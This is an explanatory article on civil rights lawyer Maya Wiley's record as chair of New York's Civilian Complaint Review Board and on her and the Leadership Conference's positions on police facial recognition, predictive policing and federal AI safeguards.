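# Maya Wiley on police surveillance and AI

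## Who is Maya Wiley, and what do police oversight and police AI involve?

Maya Wiley is an American civil rights lawyer. Since May 2022 she has led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights organisations that also takes positions on technology. In 2021 she ran for mayor of New York City, promising to put the city's police under civilian control. During the campaign she emphasised her thirteen months as chair of the Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), the city agency that investigates complaints of police misconduct and recommends discipline.

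Wiley's parents were civil rights activists. She studied psychology at Dartmouth and law at Columbia, worked for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund from 1992 to 1994 and then joined the civil division of the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, according to City & State's *Maya Wiley’s long crusade* (2021). She later co-founded the Center for Social Inclusion, a policy group concerned with racial inequality. In 2014 Mayor Bill de Blasio made her his counsel, and she was the first Black woman to hold that post for a New York mayor, according to her biography for the Senate Rules Committee. As counsel, she worked on broadband access and defended the mayor through a long dispute over his fundraising and private advisers. She was still associated with that defense when she took over the CCRB on 18 July 2016, three days after leaving City Hall.

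At the same time, she began work at the New School, a university in Manhattan, where she founded the Digital Equity Laboratory, a research group. She also served on the city's Automated Decisions Systems Task Force, which studied the software city agencies use to make decisions. That panel's formal remit has more to do with police algorithms than the CCRB's does.

### From complaint to discipline

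At the CCRB's *Public Meeting* (2017) on 13 September, two weeks after Wiley left, the agency's outreach director explained how it handles a complaint. Someone files a complaint in person, by phone, by email or online, and an intake worker speaks to them. The complaint must fit one of four categories: force, abuse of authority (such as a search without sufficient cause), discourtesy or offensive language. It then goes either to an investigator or to mediation, where the officer and the complainant sit down and talk.

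Most cases close without a full investigation. Jonathan Darche, the CCRB's executive director, told its *Public Meeting* (2017) of 24 August that the agency had fully investigated 29% of the cases it closed in July 2017. Another 67% ended in what it calls truncation, which means investigators could not finish them. This can happen when the complainant drops out, loses touch, or has a lawyer who advises silence while a criminal charge is open.

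When an investigator does finish, a panel of three board members reviews the findings. The police commissioner, the City Council and the mayor each appointed one of the three. If the panel substantiates an allegation, meaning it finds misconduct, it recommends a penalty, which can be as light as extra training or a few lost vacation days. The heaviest recommendation is formal charges, which go to the CCRB's own prosecutors, the Administrative Prosecution Unit. They try the case at police headquarters, before a deputy commissioner of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) who acts as judge.

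The police commissioner then decides whether to accept, reject or modify the verdict or plea, according to the CCRB's *Report on the Administrative Prosecution Unit* (2021). Commissioners use this power. For example, seven of the prosecution cases that closed in July 2017 had gone to trial. The trial judge found four officers guilty, and the commissioner changed one of those verdicts to not guilty.

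Yates (2024) found that the CCRB, despite its public profile, handles only a small minority of examinations of police conduct. The finding comes from *Report to the Court on Police Misconduct and Discipline*, a study for the federal court that supervises the NYPD's stop-and-frisk reforms.

In 2021, Wiley's mayoral campaign proposed moving the final say on police misconduct cases from the police commissioner to a new civilian commission. The campaign wrote in its policing platform that, over two decades, commissioners had reduced or rejected the CCRB's recommendations in about 71% of 6,900 serious misconduct charges. The passage cites no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from a 2020 New York Times investigation. French (2026), in *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight*, credits the same 71% to that investigation, and Democracy Now!'s *Thousands of New York City Police Abuse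 Allegations Ignored or Downplayed* (2020) summarised the Times's findings as about 70% of nearly 7,000 charges.

Wiley's figure is fair for serious charges but not for police discipline as a whole, because the rate varies greatly with the commissioner and the method of counting. In the first seven months of 2017, the NYPD imposed discipline in 74% of the substantiated cases that did not go to the CCRB's prosecutors, though not necessarily the penalty the board had asked for. Christopher Dunn of the New York Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Filter's *The NYPD Operates With Near-Impunity, Finds NYCLU Report*, put overrides at three in four substantiated cases. JURIST's *NYC police commissioner rejected more than half of disciplinary recommendation* (2023) reports that Commissioner Dermot Shea followed 80% of recommendations and Keechant Sewell, in 2022, fewer than half. For serious cases alone,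 ProPublica reported that the commissioner followed the board just 27% of the time in one later year, close to what one would expect from Wiley's figure.

### Thirteen months as chair

The achievement Wiley cites most from this period is the CCRB's case against Daniel Pantaleo, a police officer. Eric Garner died after Pantaleo put him in a chokehold on Staten Island on 17 July 2014. The CCRB received a complaint but paused its work in January 2015 at the request of the federal Justice Department, which was running its own investigation. The board later reviewed the evidence without publicity, substantiated the complaint and recommended charges, as Frederick Davie, then its chair, recounted at the CCRB's August *Public Meeting* (2019). At a campaign forum in 2021, Wiley listed among her credentials "getting the Daniel Pantaleo case over to the police department with charges."

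Wiley was no longer chair when the board voted. The CCRB (2017) announced her departure on 31 August 2017, effective that day. City & State puts the board's finding "just days after she left", and the Amsterdam News (2017) reported it as news in mid-September. The fullest account of her tenure, by the local news site City Limits, calls the vote her last act at the agency but, in the same sentence, places it a week after she announced her immediate departure.

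There is support for a weaker version of her claim. Former staff who criticize her on much else told City Limits that she deserves credit for forcing the case to a vote, and that her predecessor, Richard Emery, had helped push it along. The case then took two more years. In Communities United for Police Reform's *Eric Garner’s Mother & Other Advocates Demand Mayor de Blasio Stop NYPD*, Garner's mother and other campaigners accused the NYPD of stalling by withholding a case number that the prosecutors needed. The CCRB brought its charges on 18 July 2018, according to *Matter of Pantaleo v O'Neill*, a later appeal court decision. The trial began in May 2019, and the commissioner dismissed Pantaleo that August. French notes that Pantaleo is the only officer ever to lose his job after a CCRB prosecution.

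The agency also credited Wiley with success in outreach. Its staff gave 977 public presentations in 2016, more than in the previous four years combined, although she arrived in the second half of that year and cannot take credit for the whole increase. She has also said that she increased mediation. Police reform activists are unenthusiastic about mediation because an officer who agrees to it can avoid discipline.

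The Taser report did her reputation more harm. In early 2016 CCRB staff drafted a study of roughly 150 cases in which officers had used Tasers. Nearly a third involved people already in custody, and almost all involved unarmed civilians. City Hall objected in March, while Wiley was still the mayor's counsel, and a revised version was not published until a Sunday in late October, three months into her term as chair. ProPublica's *City Hall Put the Kibosh on That* compared the two versions. The draft recommended that the NYPD ban Taser use on handcuffed people, while the published version recommended tracking the practice and accepted that force against a handcuffed person is sometimes appropriate. Wiley took "full responsibility" for the delay, argued that the study covered too few cases to support its conclusions, and stood by the final version. Her objection to the sample size has some merit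 against broad claims about Taser use, but it is a weaker reason to drop the proposed ban, which does not depend on knowing how often officers use Tasers on handcuffed people.

Four anonymous former employees gave City Limits a harsher account. They said Wiley had created a senior post that overlapped with the executive director's and filled it with a former City Hall aide. They also said the agency became quieter than it had been under Emery. The executive director, Mina Malik, had warned board members in writing that the appointment could compromise the agency's integrity. She left soon afterwards for Harvard but denied that the new post was the reason. Another employee told city investigators that Wiley and her top aides took direction from the mayor's office, but the investigators could not confirm it. Dunn, speaking on the record when Wiley left, called the CCRB "disturbingly absent"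 from public debate about police misconduct.

Staff were angriest about Wiley's departure. They said she came in one day and announced that it was her last. Wiley denied leaving without warning but could not recall how much notice she gave. In 2017 she said her New School duties left too little time for the board. Four years later she gave City Limits the same reason, saying that the chair's job was voluntary but nearly full-time in practice, and that she was doing it alongside two other jobs. A former employee countered that the executive staff, not the chair, run the agency. Public records show that the city paid Wiley $4,498 for her eight months as chair in 2017, the equivalent of 13 hours' work. That is consistent with her description of a job with little pay, but it doesn't show how many hours she worked.

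Much of this criticism comes from unnamed people during an election campaign, so it warrants some caution. The documented parts (the edited report, the aide's appointment, and her departure on the day it was announced) are enough to show that she was a cautious chair who stayed close to City Hall. It is unclear whether a bolder chair could have changed much, since the chair had no power to remove the commissioner's final authority.

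### The board's reach over technology

Technology came up in Wiley's term mainly as evidence. At the August 2017 meeting, a week before she left, Darche reported that investigators had reached a firm finding in 44% of the fully investigated July cases with video, against 36% of those without. Wiley took this to mean that the board substantiated more complaints when it had video. This was a slight misreading, because the figure also counts findings that cleared the officer. She then asked whether footage from police body cameras, which the NYPD was still piloting, was making a difference yet. Darche said it was too new to tell. That June, the CCRB had also published a report on officers who interfered with civilians filming them.

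None of this gave the board authority over surveillance. The four complaint categories all concern what an officer does to a person. Someone whom police stopped because of a software error could have complained about the stop, but the board could not decide whether the NYPD bought the software, what data went into it or how accurate it had to be. It could only comment on those decisions. The CCRB's *Annual Report 2017* lists among the agency's aims reporting policy matters to the commissioner and the public, and advocating policy changes, which is roughly what the Taser report was meant to do. Wiley may well have learned from her year there to distrust a police department that has the final say over its own conduct, but that experience does little to explain any detailed view of facial recognition.

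In November 2019 voters approved changes to the city charter that let the board investigate false statements by officers under investigation and require the commissioner to explain in writing any departure from its recommendations. The basic arrangement has otherwise stayed the same. When French described it in May 2026, the CCRB could investigate five categories of on-duty behaviour, only 11 of its 15 seats were filled, and the agency had cancelled panels because it lacked people to sit on them. Investigators still had to ask the NYPD for body-camera footage, because Mayor Eric Adams, on his last day in office, had vetoed a bill giving them automatic access, and the City Council failed to revive it.

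The commissioner also kept the final say over discipline. In 2025 Commissioner Jessica Tisch overturned the guilty verdict against Jonathan Rivera, a lieutenant who had shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop, although the NYPD's trial judge had recommended his dismissal. As a candidate, Mayor Zohran Mamdani briefly favoured giving the CCRB the final say, but he dropped the idea and kept Tisch on. The change would require amending both state law and the city charter.

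The board still has no authority over surveillance systems. A separate inspector general examines the NYPD's wider practices and audits its compliance with the POST Act, the 2020 city law that requires the department to publish policies on the surveillance tools it uses. French reports that the inspector general's office shrank from 37 staff to three under Adams.

### How the two tools work

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of someone the police cannot name, often a still from a security camera. An analyst may crop or brighten it. The software locates the face and converts it into a long list of numbers, called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates. The software compares the new template with every template in a database, which might hold arrest photographs, and returns the most similar faces in ranked order. Some face will always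 rank first, even if the person in the picture is not in the database, so operators can set a minimum similarity score. A low minimum allows more false matches, in which the software matches two different people, while a high minimum misses more of the right people. An examiner looks over the candidates and picks one or none. Police policies commonly treat that pick as a lead only, so detectives are supposed to find other evidence, such as a witness's identification, before arresting anybody.

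Predictive policing forecasts cover either places or people. Forecasts about places use the type, location and time of past reported crimes. The software divides the city into small cells and estimates how much crime to expect in each during the coming shift. One common design starts with a cell's long-run average and adds an amount for each recent crime nearby, adding less for older or more distant crimes. This model suits burglary fairly well because burglars often return to the same few streets. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked cells, where officers may just make themselves visible or may stop and question people. Any crimes and arrests they record can become input for later forecasts, which is one way bias can enter. Forecasts about people use arrest records, past shootings and known associates to give each person a risk score. Police may respond to a high score with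 a warning visit or closer watching.

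## What has Wiley said about police surveillance and AI?

Wiley made her clearest statement on police AI in May 2021, in a three-sentence answer to a survey while she was running for mayor. She opposed facial recognition and predictive policing because she considered both racially biased, but she did not say whether the city should ban them. As head of the Leadership Conference, she has since spoken to senators and the White House about AI, using examples mainly from health care, hiring and elections.

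### The survey answer

Columbia University's Justice Lab and JustLeadershipUSA, a group that campaigns to reduce imprisonment, sent the survey to every mayoral candidate they could reach, and six answered. In one question, they asked candidates what their position was on the NYPD's use of the two technologies and what safeguards should protect New Yorkers from intrusive and discriminatory surveillance.

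Wiley wrote in the *NYC Mayoral Race Survey* (2021) that she was "opposed to the use of facial recognition and predictive policing technology". She said studies had shown that both were racist and biased against people of color, particularly Black Americans, but she cited no specific study. She added that the best protection was "transparent accountability grounded in data".

Columbia Justice Lab and JustLeadershipUSA pointed out in *NYC Mayoral Race Criminal Justice Questionnaire Results* (2021), a memo summarising the answers, that Wiley had not said whether she supported an outright ban on facial recognition. In a letter of 30 March, EPIC's *Introduction Of New York City Facial Recognition Ban* (2021), civil rights and community groups had already urged the City Council's speaker to introduce one. Panjwani reported in *Where Do NYC Candidates Stand On Surveillance?* that 87.5% of the candidates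 who answered another survey, across all the city's races, wanted to ban facial recognition.

Still, the omission is weak evidence that Wiley had considered a ban and rejected it, because the question did not mention one and prompted candidates to discuss safeguards. In answer to a later question, she said she supported a ban on sharing data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations.

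Her sentence about accountability fits less easily with a ban, since people don't need protection from a tool the police have stopped using. But "surveillance" covers much more than these two tools, and she may have meant accountability as the remedy for the rest. A mayor can press the police commissioner to stop using software without waiting for a new law, so "opposed to the use" is a stronger statement from a candidate than from an activist, although Wiley did not promise to give the order.

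Two of her rivals took clearer positions. Dianne Morales, a former nonprofit executive, supported a "complete ban" on both technologies. She called them a breeding ground for racial profiling and objected that they led to more surveillance, arrests, traffic stops and interrogations of Black and brown New Yorkers. Shaun Donovan, a former federal housing secretary, thought advanced surveillance could help against terrorism and organised crime, but also pointed to false accusations against Black men. He would have limited the technology to uses required for public safety, added civilian and judicial oversight, and disclosed cases of misuse.

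Wiley judged the technology much as Morales did, but she proposed a remedy closer to Donovan's. Her objection in the survey was narrower than Morales's, because it would no longer apply to a facial recognition system once its racial bias was removed. Morales could still object to such a system, because an accurate one can also lead to more stops and interrogations.

Art Chang, a less prominent candidate, gave the most specific answer, and Wiley's had nothing as detailed. Chang wanted to ban both technologies, along with police drones, purchases of location data and geofence warrants, which make a technology company identify the phones that were in a given area.

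### Why Vice found no position

Vice asked eight leading Democrats earlier that spring whether they would ban police use of facial recognition, for its article *Only One NYC Mayor Candidate Is Promising to Ban Facial Recognition*. Morales said yes, Donovan described safeguards, and the other six, including Wiley, did not reply. Vice found no public stance from Wiley on the technology, only a line on her website criticising traditional policing that "targets hotspots and prioritizes surveillance over privacy".

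The timing probably explains why Vice missed her survey answer. Candidates had until 7 May to respond, and the organisers asked them not to release their answers early. Columbia Justice Lab and JustLeadershipUSA released the full set on 26 May (*Columbia Justice Lab/JLUSA Release NYC Mayoral Candidate Survey*, 2021).

Vice seems to have published its undated article between late April and roughly the third week of May 2021. The article quotes Wiley's policing plan, which mentions the 20 April verdict against Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer who murdered George Floyd. In a list of articles by Feathers, a Vice reporter, it appears directly below a story about a dermatology app that Google announced on 18 May, and the list seems to run from newest to oldest.

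So the article most likely appeared before Wiley's answer became public, though it is unclear whether she had already written it. Either way, Vice was probably right that she had no public position at the time, and voters learned of one less than four weeks before the 22 June primary.

### A commission and a data office

Wiley had a fairly detailed structure in mind for "transparent accountability grounded in data." In her survey answer she referred back to her proposals on police misconduct, which her campaign set out at length in its policing plan. The plan does not name facial recognition or predictive policing, but it does propose two bodies that could have dealt with them.

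The more powerful one was a civilian Commission on Public Safety Oversight and Accountability. The mayor would nominate its members and the City Council would approve them. The commission would take over final decisions on discipline. It would also review every NYPD policy, procedure and practice, and could order changes. The police commissioner would have to follow the commission's policy direction when drawing up the department's budget. The commission would publish an annual report with the data the public needed to check its work.

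The commission would get part of its evidence from an office called Compstat for Public Safety. CompStat is the NYPD's long-standing system for tracking crime figures and holding local commanders to account for them, and Wiley blamed it for encouraging over-policing. Her version would apply the same method to the police. Experts would look for situations where biased policing is likely, such as foot chases or approaches to people with open warrants for minor offences, and recommend new rules, training or staffing. The plan credits similar models from two criminal justice reform organisations, the Vera Institute and the Center for Policing Equity.

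The office could apply this to facial recognition by collecting records of searches and comparing the results by race. If it found that the software produced more false matches for Black people, it could recommend a higher minimum similarity score, a rule requiring other evidence before an arrest, or an end to the searches. The commission could then make the recommendation binding. Wiley's plan would therefore have given the city a body able to stop the NYPD from using facial recognition, but she left open whether it should.

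The data office also complicates her opposition to predictive policing, because working out where biased policing is likely to occur is itself a forecast from past data. Wiley seems to have objected to what the police did with prediction, and perhaps to who controlled it, rather than to prediction itself. Like predictive policing, her office would have relied heavily on information that the police record about their own work. If officers logged facial recognition searches badly or not at all, its experts would have had little to analyse.

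Wiley was firmer about immigration. In the survey she supported a ban on data-sharing and all other collaboration between city agencies and ICE. She described the case of Javier Castillo Maradiaga, a 27-year-old with temporary protection from deportation. The NYPD arrested him for jaywalking in December 2019 and handed him to ICE, which held him for 15 months. Wiley said the handover broke a 2014 city law.

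Her policing plan is less sweeping. It would remove the NYPD from immigration enforcement, "particularly" from sharing information after non-violent arrests, and enforce the 2014 law. Unlike a complete ban on collaboration, that law lets police hand over people convicted of violent or serious crimes. Still, the plan would have restricted what could be done with some police data after it was collected, which is more than Wiley specified for facial recognition.

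### Whether disclosure would be enough

New York already had a transparency law, the POST Act, which the City Council passed a year before the primary. It required the NYPD to publish its surveillance policies and consider public comments on them. The department posted drafts in January 2021 and had to review comments submitted by 25 February, according to Amnesty International USA's *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call on NYC and NY State*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, criticised the drafts over threats to privacy, civil liberties and racial equity.

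If the NYPD had followed the Act perfectly, New Yorkers could have read that the department uses facial recognition, what it uses it for and what rules officers must follow. But Wiley's complaint was that the tools are biased, and disclosure would not change how often the software produces a false match, or whether it does so more often for Black people. It also would not give New Yorkers any power to stop the searches.

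Figures on outcomes would come closer to meeting her objection. The NYPD could publish the number of searches, the race of the people examiners picked out, the arrests that followed and the cases in which the software had the wrong person. Researchers could then test for bias, though they would probably undercount the errors, because the figures would include only the false matches that someone discovered. Even good figures are useless if nobody with authority over the police has to respond to them. Wiley's remedy therefore depends heavily on the binding commission, without which it would only be a more informative version of the POST Act.

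Later events in New York politics fit this argument. In 2020 Eric Adams, then Brooklyn borough president, wrote a memo suggesting that auditors look for savings in the NYPD's spending on facial recognition, according to a Daily News report that Vice cited. He was elected mayor in 2021, and by February 2022 he wanted to expand the use of facial recognition to find suspects, as WNYC's *Why Adams Wants to Expand Facial Recognition Tech* (2022) reported. The POST Act did not prevent a mayor from seeking this expansion.

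People who wanted to end police use of the technology had to pursue separate legislation. Biometric Update's *New York senate committee advances ban on police use of biometric surveillance* reports that a New York State Senate committee voted 5–2 in May 2025 to advance a bill against police use of biometric surveillance. The bill covers more than facial recognition, because biometric technology can also recognise people by other traits, such as fingerprints.

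Disclosure was still useful, because it is hard to campaign against a tool without knowing that the police own it. Amnesty and its allies also used the comment process to collect public objections. Donovan called the Act "a good start", which seems about right.

### Surveillance that nobody complains about

Wiley's year at the CCRB may help explain why she wanted an office that looks for bias in data. The board usually acts on complaints, and people can't complain about a search they don't know about.

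For example, a detective might run a picture from a shop's camera through the software, choose one of the faces it returns and show that photograph to a witness. If the witness recognises the person, police may mention only the witness when they question that person. They tell the other people on the software's list nothing. Predictive policing can be even harder to notice, because residents see a patrol car but not the forecast police used to decide where to send it.

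The NYPD used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, half of them in 2019, according to Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*. Amnesty adds that for most of these cases the public does not know where, when or why the technology was used, and that the NYPD refused its request for information. Wiley's time as chair of the CCRB fell within the 2016 to 2019 period.

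This connection between the board and surveillance technology is an inference. Wiley's policing plan draws on her experience as chair to explain the agency's limited influence and to call for a bigger budget, but it does not link that experience to facial recognition or predictive policing.

Some of her other answers do fit the inference. In *2021 Candidate Questionnaire*, a form dated 17 May for the good-government group Citizens Union, Wiley (2021) agreed that the CCRB should be able to open an investigation without an individual complaint. She also agreed that it should get prompt and full access to body-camera footage, disciplinary records and any other NYPD material relevant to its cases. She gave no reasons for either answer.

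With both changes, the board's investigators could have opened a case on hidden surveillance and asked for the records if a defence lawyer or whistleblower told them about a doubtful search. But they would still have needed that tip, and the board would still have had no authority over the software itself.

This inference has limits because some people do find out, including Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match. A system that relies on complaints may therefore catch the most serious errors after the harm is done, but it is likely to miss the much larger number of searches that end without an arrest.

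Wiley objected in general terms to oversight that comes too late. "Meaningful oversight and accountability cannot only happen once the violence has already occurred," her campaign wrote in its policing plan. The passage is about police violence, but two years later she made much the same point about AI.

### National remarks on AI

On 12 July 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met civil rights, labour and consumer leaders to discuss AI. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris’s Meeting* (2023) lists Wiley as a participant. According to theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), she told a reporter that AI could discriminate directly and also widen racial, income and gender gaps. Her examples were a health care algorithm that treated Black and white patients differently and an Amazon hiring tool that disadvantaged women. Harris raised the effect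 of AI on "our systems of justice", but neither of Wiley's examples involved police.

Wiley's call for the government to enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is more relevant to policing. Title VI prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which includes police departments that take federal grants, although she was talking about companies at the time. She also wanted companies to find and prevent problems before they started, "because we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are". Applied to police, that principle would favour testing facial recognition before officers use it rather than compensating people after a wrongful arrest.

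Nine days later the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. Wiley responded in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Companies’ Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023) by calling for "real oversight, transparency and accountability". Her mayoral campaign had used similar language, but here she was addressing the AI industry.

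On 13 September Wiley attended the first of the Senate's nine private AI Insight Forums (Miller, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, 2023). More than 65 senators came, along with Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Tech Policy Press' *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) lists national security, elections and work among the topics.

Because the meeting was closed, Wiley's own account is one of the better sources for her part in it. Two days later she spoke to the podcast host Tammy Haddad. *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023) summarises the conversation and describes her as one of only four advocates in the room. Wiley said Musk had taken the headlines with a warning about the end of civilisation and ignored the ways AI was already affecting people's lives. That complaint could easily cover wrongful arrests, but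 the summary does not mention police.

Her longest statement on AI that month was about elections. In *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate*, Wiley (2023) warned the Senate Rules Committee on 27 September about deepfakes (realistic but fabricated recordings) and disinformation aimed at voters of color. One of her examples involved police, though not their use of technology. It was a fake video in which a candidate for mayor of Chicago appeared to say that an officer could once have killed 17 or 18 civilians without anyone caring.

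Wiley took a milder view of technology in this testimony than she had in 2021. She called it a tool that needs checks against deliberate misuse, and she welcomed the "positive possibilities" of AI. She need not have changed her mind about police, since a person can think that AI is useful in general but that facial recognition is too biased for police to use. A month later, in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), she added that AI can hurt people even when its users mean well. This fits her objection to police AI better than the focus on deliberate misuse, because software can be biased without any officer intending it.

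In May 2024 Wiley commented on a bipartisan Senate plan for AI legislation. "Technological innovation is not truly innovative until it includes all of us," she said in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship* (2024). The remark is about AI in general and is weak evidence of her position on police surveillance. Her colleague K.J. Bagchi gave the coalition's testimony on facial recognition to the US Commission on Civil Rights (*Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights*).

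## What does the Leadership Conference want from police who use AI?

The Leadership Conference wants police to stop using facial recognition. If police use it anyway, the group wants proof beforehand that the software works without bias, and outside testing afterwards. It has also criticised predictive policing since 2016, but its demands on that subject are much vaguer.

Both positions are older than Wiley's presidency. Most of the documents address Congress or federal departments rather than police chiefs. Federal policy can still affect local police, because federal grants help pay for their technology and the organisation expects them to follow federal standards.

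### Predictive policing

On 31 August 2016 the Leadership Conference and 16 other groups published a joint statement against predictive policing. They argued that the forecasts relied on such limited and biased data that the software reinforced old injustices while making them look respectable. According to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), they also accused vendors of seeking gag clauses and of asking departments to spend officers' time fighting public records requests.

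Wade Henderson, the organisation's president at the time, called the practice "fortune-teller policing". He objected to both the biased data and the vendors' secrecy, which make each other worse. If arrest records are skewed, someone outside the department needs to see how the software uses them, and secretive vendors prevent that.

The groups did not call for a ban in the press release. They even described good uses of police data, such as finding people with mental illness who need treatment, or giving early warning of officers with a harmful pattern of behaviour. The early-warning idea resembles the data office Wiley proposed as a candidate five years later, though there is no sign that she took it from the coalition.

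The demand has become only slightly more definite since then. In a comment to the Justice Department in May 2024, the Leadership Conference (2024) listed predictive policing among the uses of AI that affect people's rights, alongside gunshot detection and risk scores for parole. It asked for general safeguards covering all of these uses. It also cited its own public safety platform. *Vision for Justice Platform Relaunched to Envision New Paradigm for Public Safety* lists "ending high-tech harm and the surveillance state" among the platform's aims. The platform calls on the federal government to ban or suspend some systems. The comment does not name them, but predictive policing is plausibly among them.

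### Six concerns about facial recognition

The organisation made a firmer demand about facial recognition in a joint statement on 3 June 2021, about a week after Wiley's survey answer became public. It issued the statement with Upturn, a technology research group, and the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank. About 40 organisations signed. New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021) sets out six concerns. The Leadership Conference's technology counsel repeated them to a House subcommittee that July (Lee (2021), in *Statement of Bertram Lee, Counsel for Media and Technology*).

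Even perfectly accurate software could cause harm, because police are likely to use it most in the communities they already police most heavily. Many departments also search databases of arrest photographs, in which Black and brown people are overrepresented. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of shoplifting, but police run searches only on footage from one of them. Even if every match were correct, all the arrests would come from that neighbourhood.

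**Loss of privacy.** With a network of cameras, police could use the software to follow almost anyone through public places. At least 31 states let police run or request searches of driver's licence photographs, so a search can include people who have never been arrested. The groups thought continuous tracking might be unlawful under *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that limited police access to phone location records without a warrant.

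**Deterred speech and protest.** Police can use the software to identify people at a demonstration or a religious service. They can also check a crowd for people with outstanding warrants for minor offences and arrest them on the spot. The groups argued that some people would stay away for fear of this.

**Due process.** Prosecutors and police often do not tell defendants that a search took place. A defence lawyer who finds out still needs to know which software the police used, how its makers trained it, and what the analyst did to the picture. Companies may refuse to explain their algorithms, calling them trade secrets.

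People who posed for a driver's licence or posted pictures online did not agree to have faceprints (another word for templates) taken from their photos for police searches. By 2021 Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, had collected more than three billion faceprints from websites.

The groups cited federal tests in which false matches were more common for Black, Asian and Indigenous people. A system that made no false matches would remove this concern, but equal error rates would not be enough. If the software produced a false match in one search in a thousand for every race, but police ran three times as many searches for Black suspects as for white ones, roughly three times as many Black people as white people would face a false match.

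Only the concern about misidentification depends mainly on software errors. The threats to privacy and protest would grow as the software improved, because a reliable tracking tool is more useful to police. Better accuracy would not resolve the concern about consent, and although defendants would have fewer errors to uncover, police could still hide the search. The coalition's case is therefore broader than Wiley's in 2021, which rested on racial bias.

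The argument that facial recognition causes harm regardless of its accuracy also applies to almost any effective police tool, which is an obvious weakness. Fingerprinting also falls hardest on the people police investigate most, and few people want to ban it. A critic could fairly say that the remedy is to change whom police investigate. The best reply is probably that facial recognition can scan whole crowds from a distance without anybody knowing. But that reply relies partly on the concerns about privacy and protest, so the argument is more convincing alongside them than alone.

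### Ban or moratorium?

The 2021 coalition wrote that the most comprehensive remedy would be for police to stop using facial recognition entirely. It then called for "a ban or moratorium".

A moratorium that ended once the software passed an accuracy test would address misidentification but leave most of the coalition's other concerns unresolved. The coalition's reasoning therefore supports a ban, or at least a moratorium with conditions that go well beyond accuracy.

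The vague wording was probably a compromise. In February 2021 the Leadership Conference had joined the American Civil Liberties Union and dozens of other groups in asking President Biden for a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition. The hunt for the 6 January Capitol rioters had just led to calls for more of it. In their letter, which Access Now (2021) published, the groups replied that the technology was unnecessary because rioters' own social media posts had led to many arrests. Common Dreams (2021) reported that the groups also wanted to restrict state and local spending of federal money on the technology, and backed a bill by Senator Ed Markey to write the moratorium into law. Congress did not pass the bill. Some signatories, including Access Now, wanted a full ban, but the Leadership Conference had not committed to one.

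Under Wiley, the organisation has used stronger language about facial recognition while also preparing for the possibility that it won't be banned. In March 2024, Bagchi, who then ran its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, told the US Commission on Civil Rights that facial recognition threatens civil rights and should not be used, under a heading that technology threatening civil rights should be banned. The testimony also lists safeguards in case agencies use it anyway, and its last line calls for a ban "if" a system threatens civil rights. Read literally, that line would replace a general ban with a judgment about each system.

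The organisation made its clearest statement about ordinary police work at a press briefing that September. Tierra Bradford, who managed its justice reform programme, said police should not use facial recognition to identify suspects. She cited inaccuracy and misuse, according to the Leadership Conference's *Advocates Ring Alarm on Civil Rights Abuses of Facial Recognition Technology*. Detectives want the software mainly to identify suspects, so this comes close to a ban in practice, though it would still allow some of the uses Bagchi had mentioned, such as identifying victims.

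### The safeguards it asked for in 2024

Bagchi's list drew on draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. It was therefore a list for federal agencies, including federal law enforcement. They should:

- use no AI system unless evidence shows that it is not biased
- assess its effects before deployment, test it in real conditions, get independent evaluations and keep monitoring it
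- make its workings transparent and explainable
- train the staff who buy or use it
- consult the groups it affects
- provide a remedy for people it harms
- consider disparate impact, which means a worse effect on one group even if nobody intended it.

Bagchi also wanted agencies to make their systems accessible to people with disabilities and to seek public comment regularly. Bagchi testified that the federal housing department was right to bar automated surveillance and facial recognition in public housing.

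These safeguards address some of the 2021 concerns better than others. Testing could reduce misidentification, and transparency would help defendants. But a system could pass every test for bias and still let police record who attended a protest. The duty to consider disparate impact might cover where police run their searches, although an agency can consider that impact without changing its practices.

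The May comment went to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, which was preparing a report on AI in criminal justice. The Leadership Conference and six other groups wrote that the arguments for banning or pausing facial recognition were "apparent". They then acknowledged that police technology was already widespread and spent most of the comment on how to control it. They asked the department to take five immediate steps:

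- issue a policy statement with other agencies on how to recognise unlawful discrimination by algorithms
- set up a working group to build the government's own capacity to test for it
- require organisations to test their systems and look for less discriminatory alternatives
- require them to collect the demographic information they need for those tests
- meet outside groups regularly to report progress and hear concerns.

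They wanted the department's report to recommend formal governance of AI, explainable systems, less biased data, regular audits, staff training, and research that involved the affected communities. They also asked for enough money and technical staff to enforce civil rights law, and for new laws to fill gaps in existing ones. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, for instance, does not cover sex discrimination.

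In the comment, the groups warned that having a person check the software's output may not prevent errors, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. This directly challenges the usual police defence that a match is only a lead. The groups' request for demographic data is in tension with the 2021 complaint about faceprints, since testing for racial bias may require collecting more personal information about the people at risk.

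### What became of the federal policies

Within a year of the May comment, the federal government had revoked or replaced most of the policies the comment relied on. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 orders on AI and racial equity and a 2022 order on police accountability. At the September 2024 briefing, the Leadership Conference's staff were still looking forward to a Justice Department study of facial recognition under the police accountability order. The department did publish its report on AI in criminal justice in December 2024.

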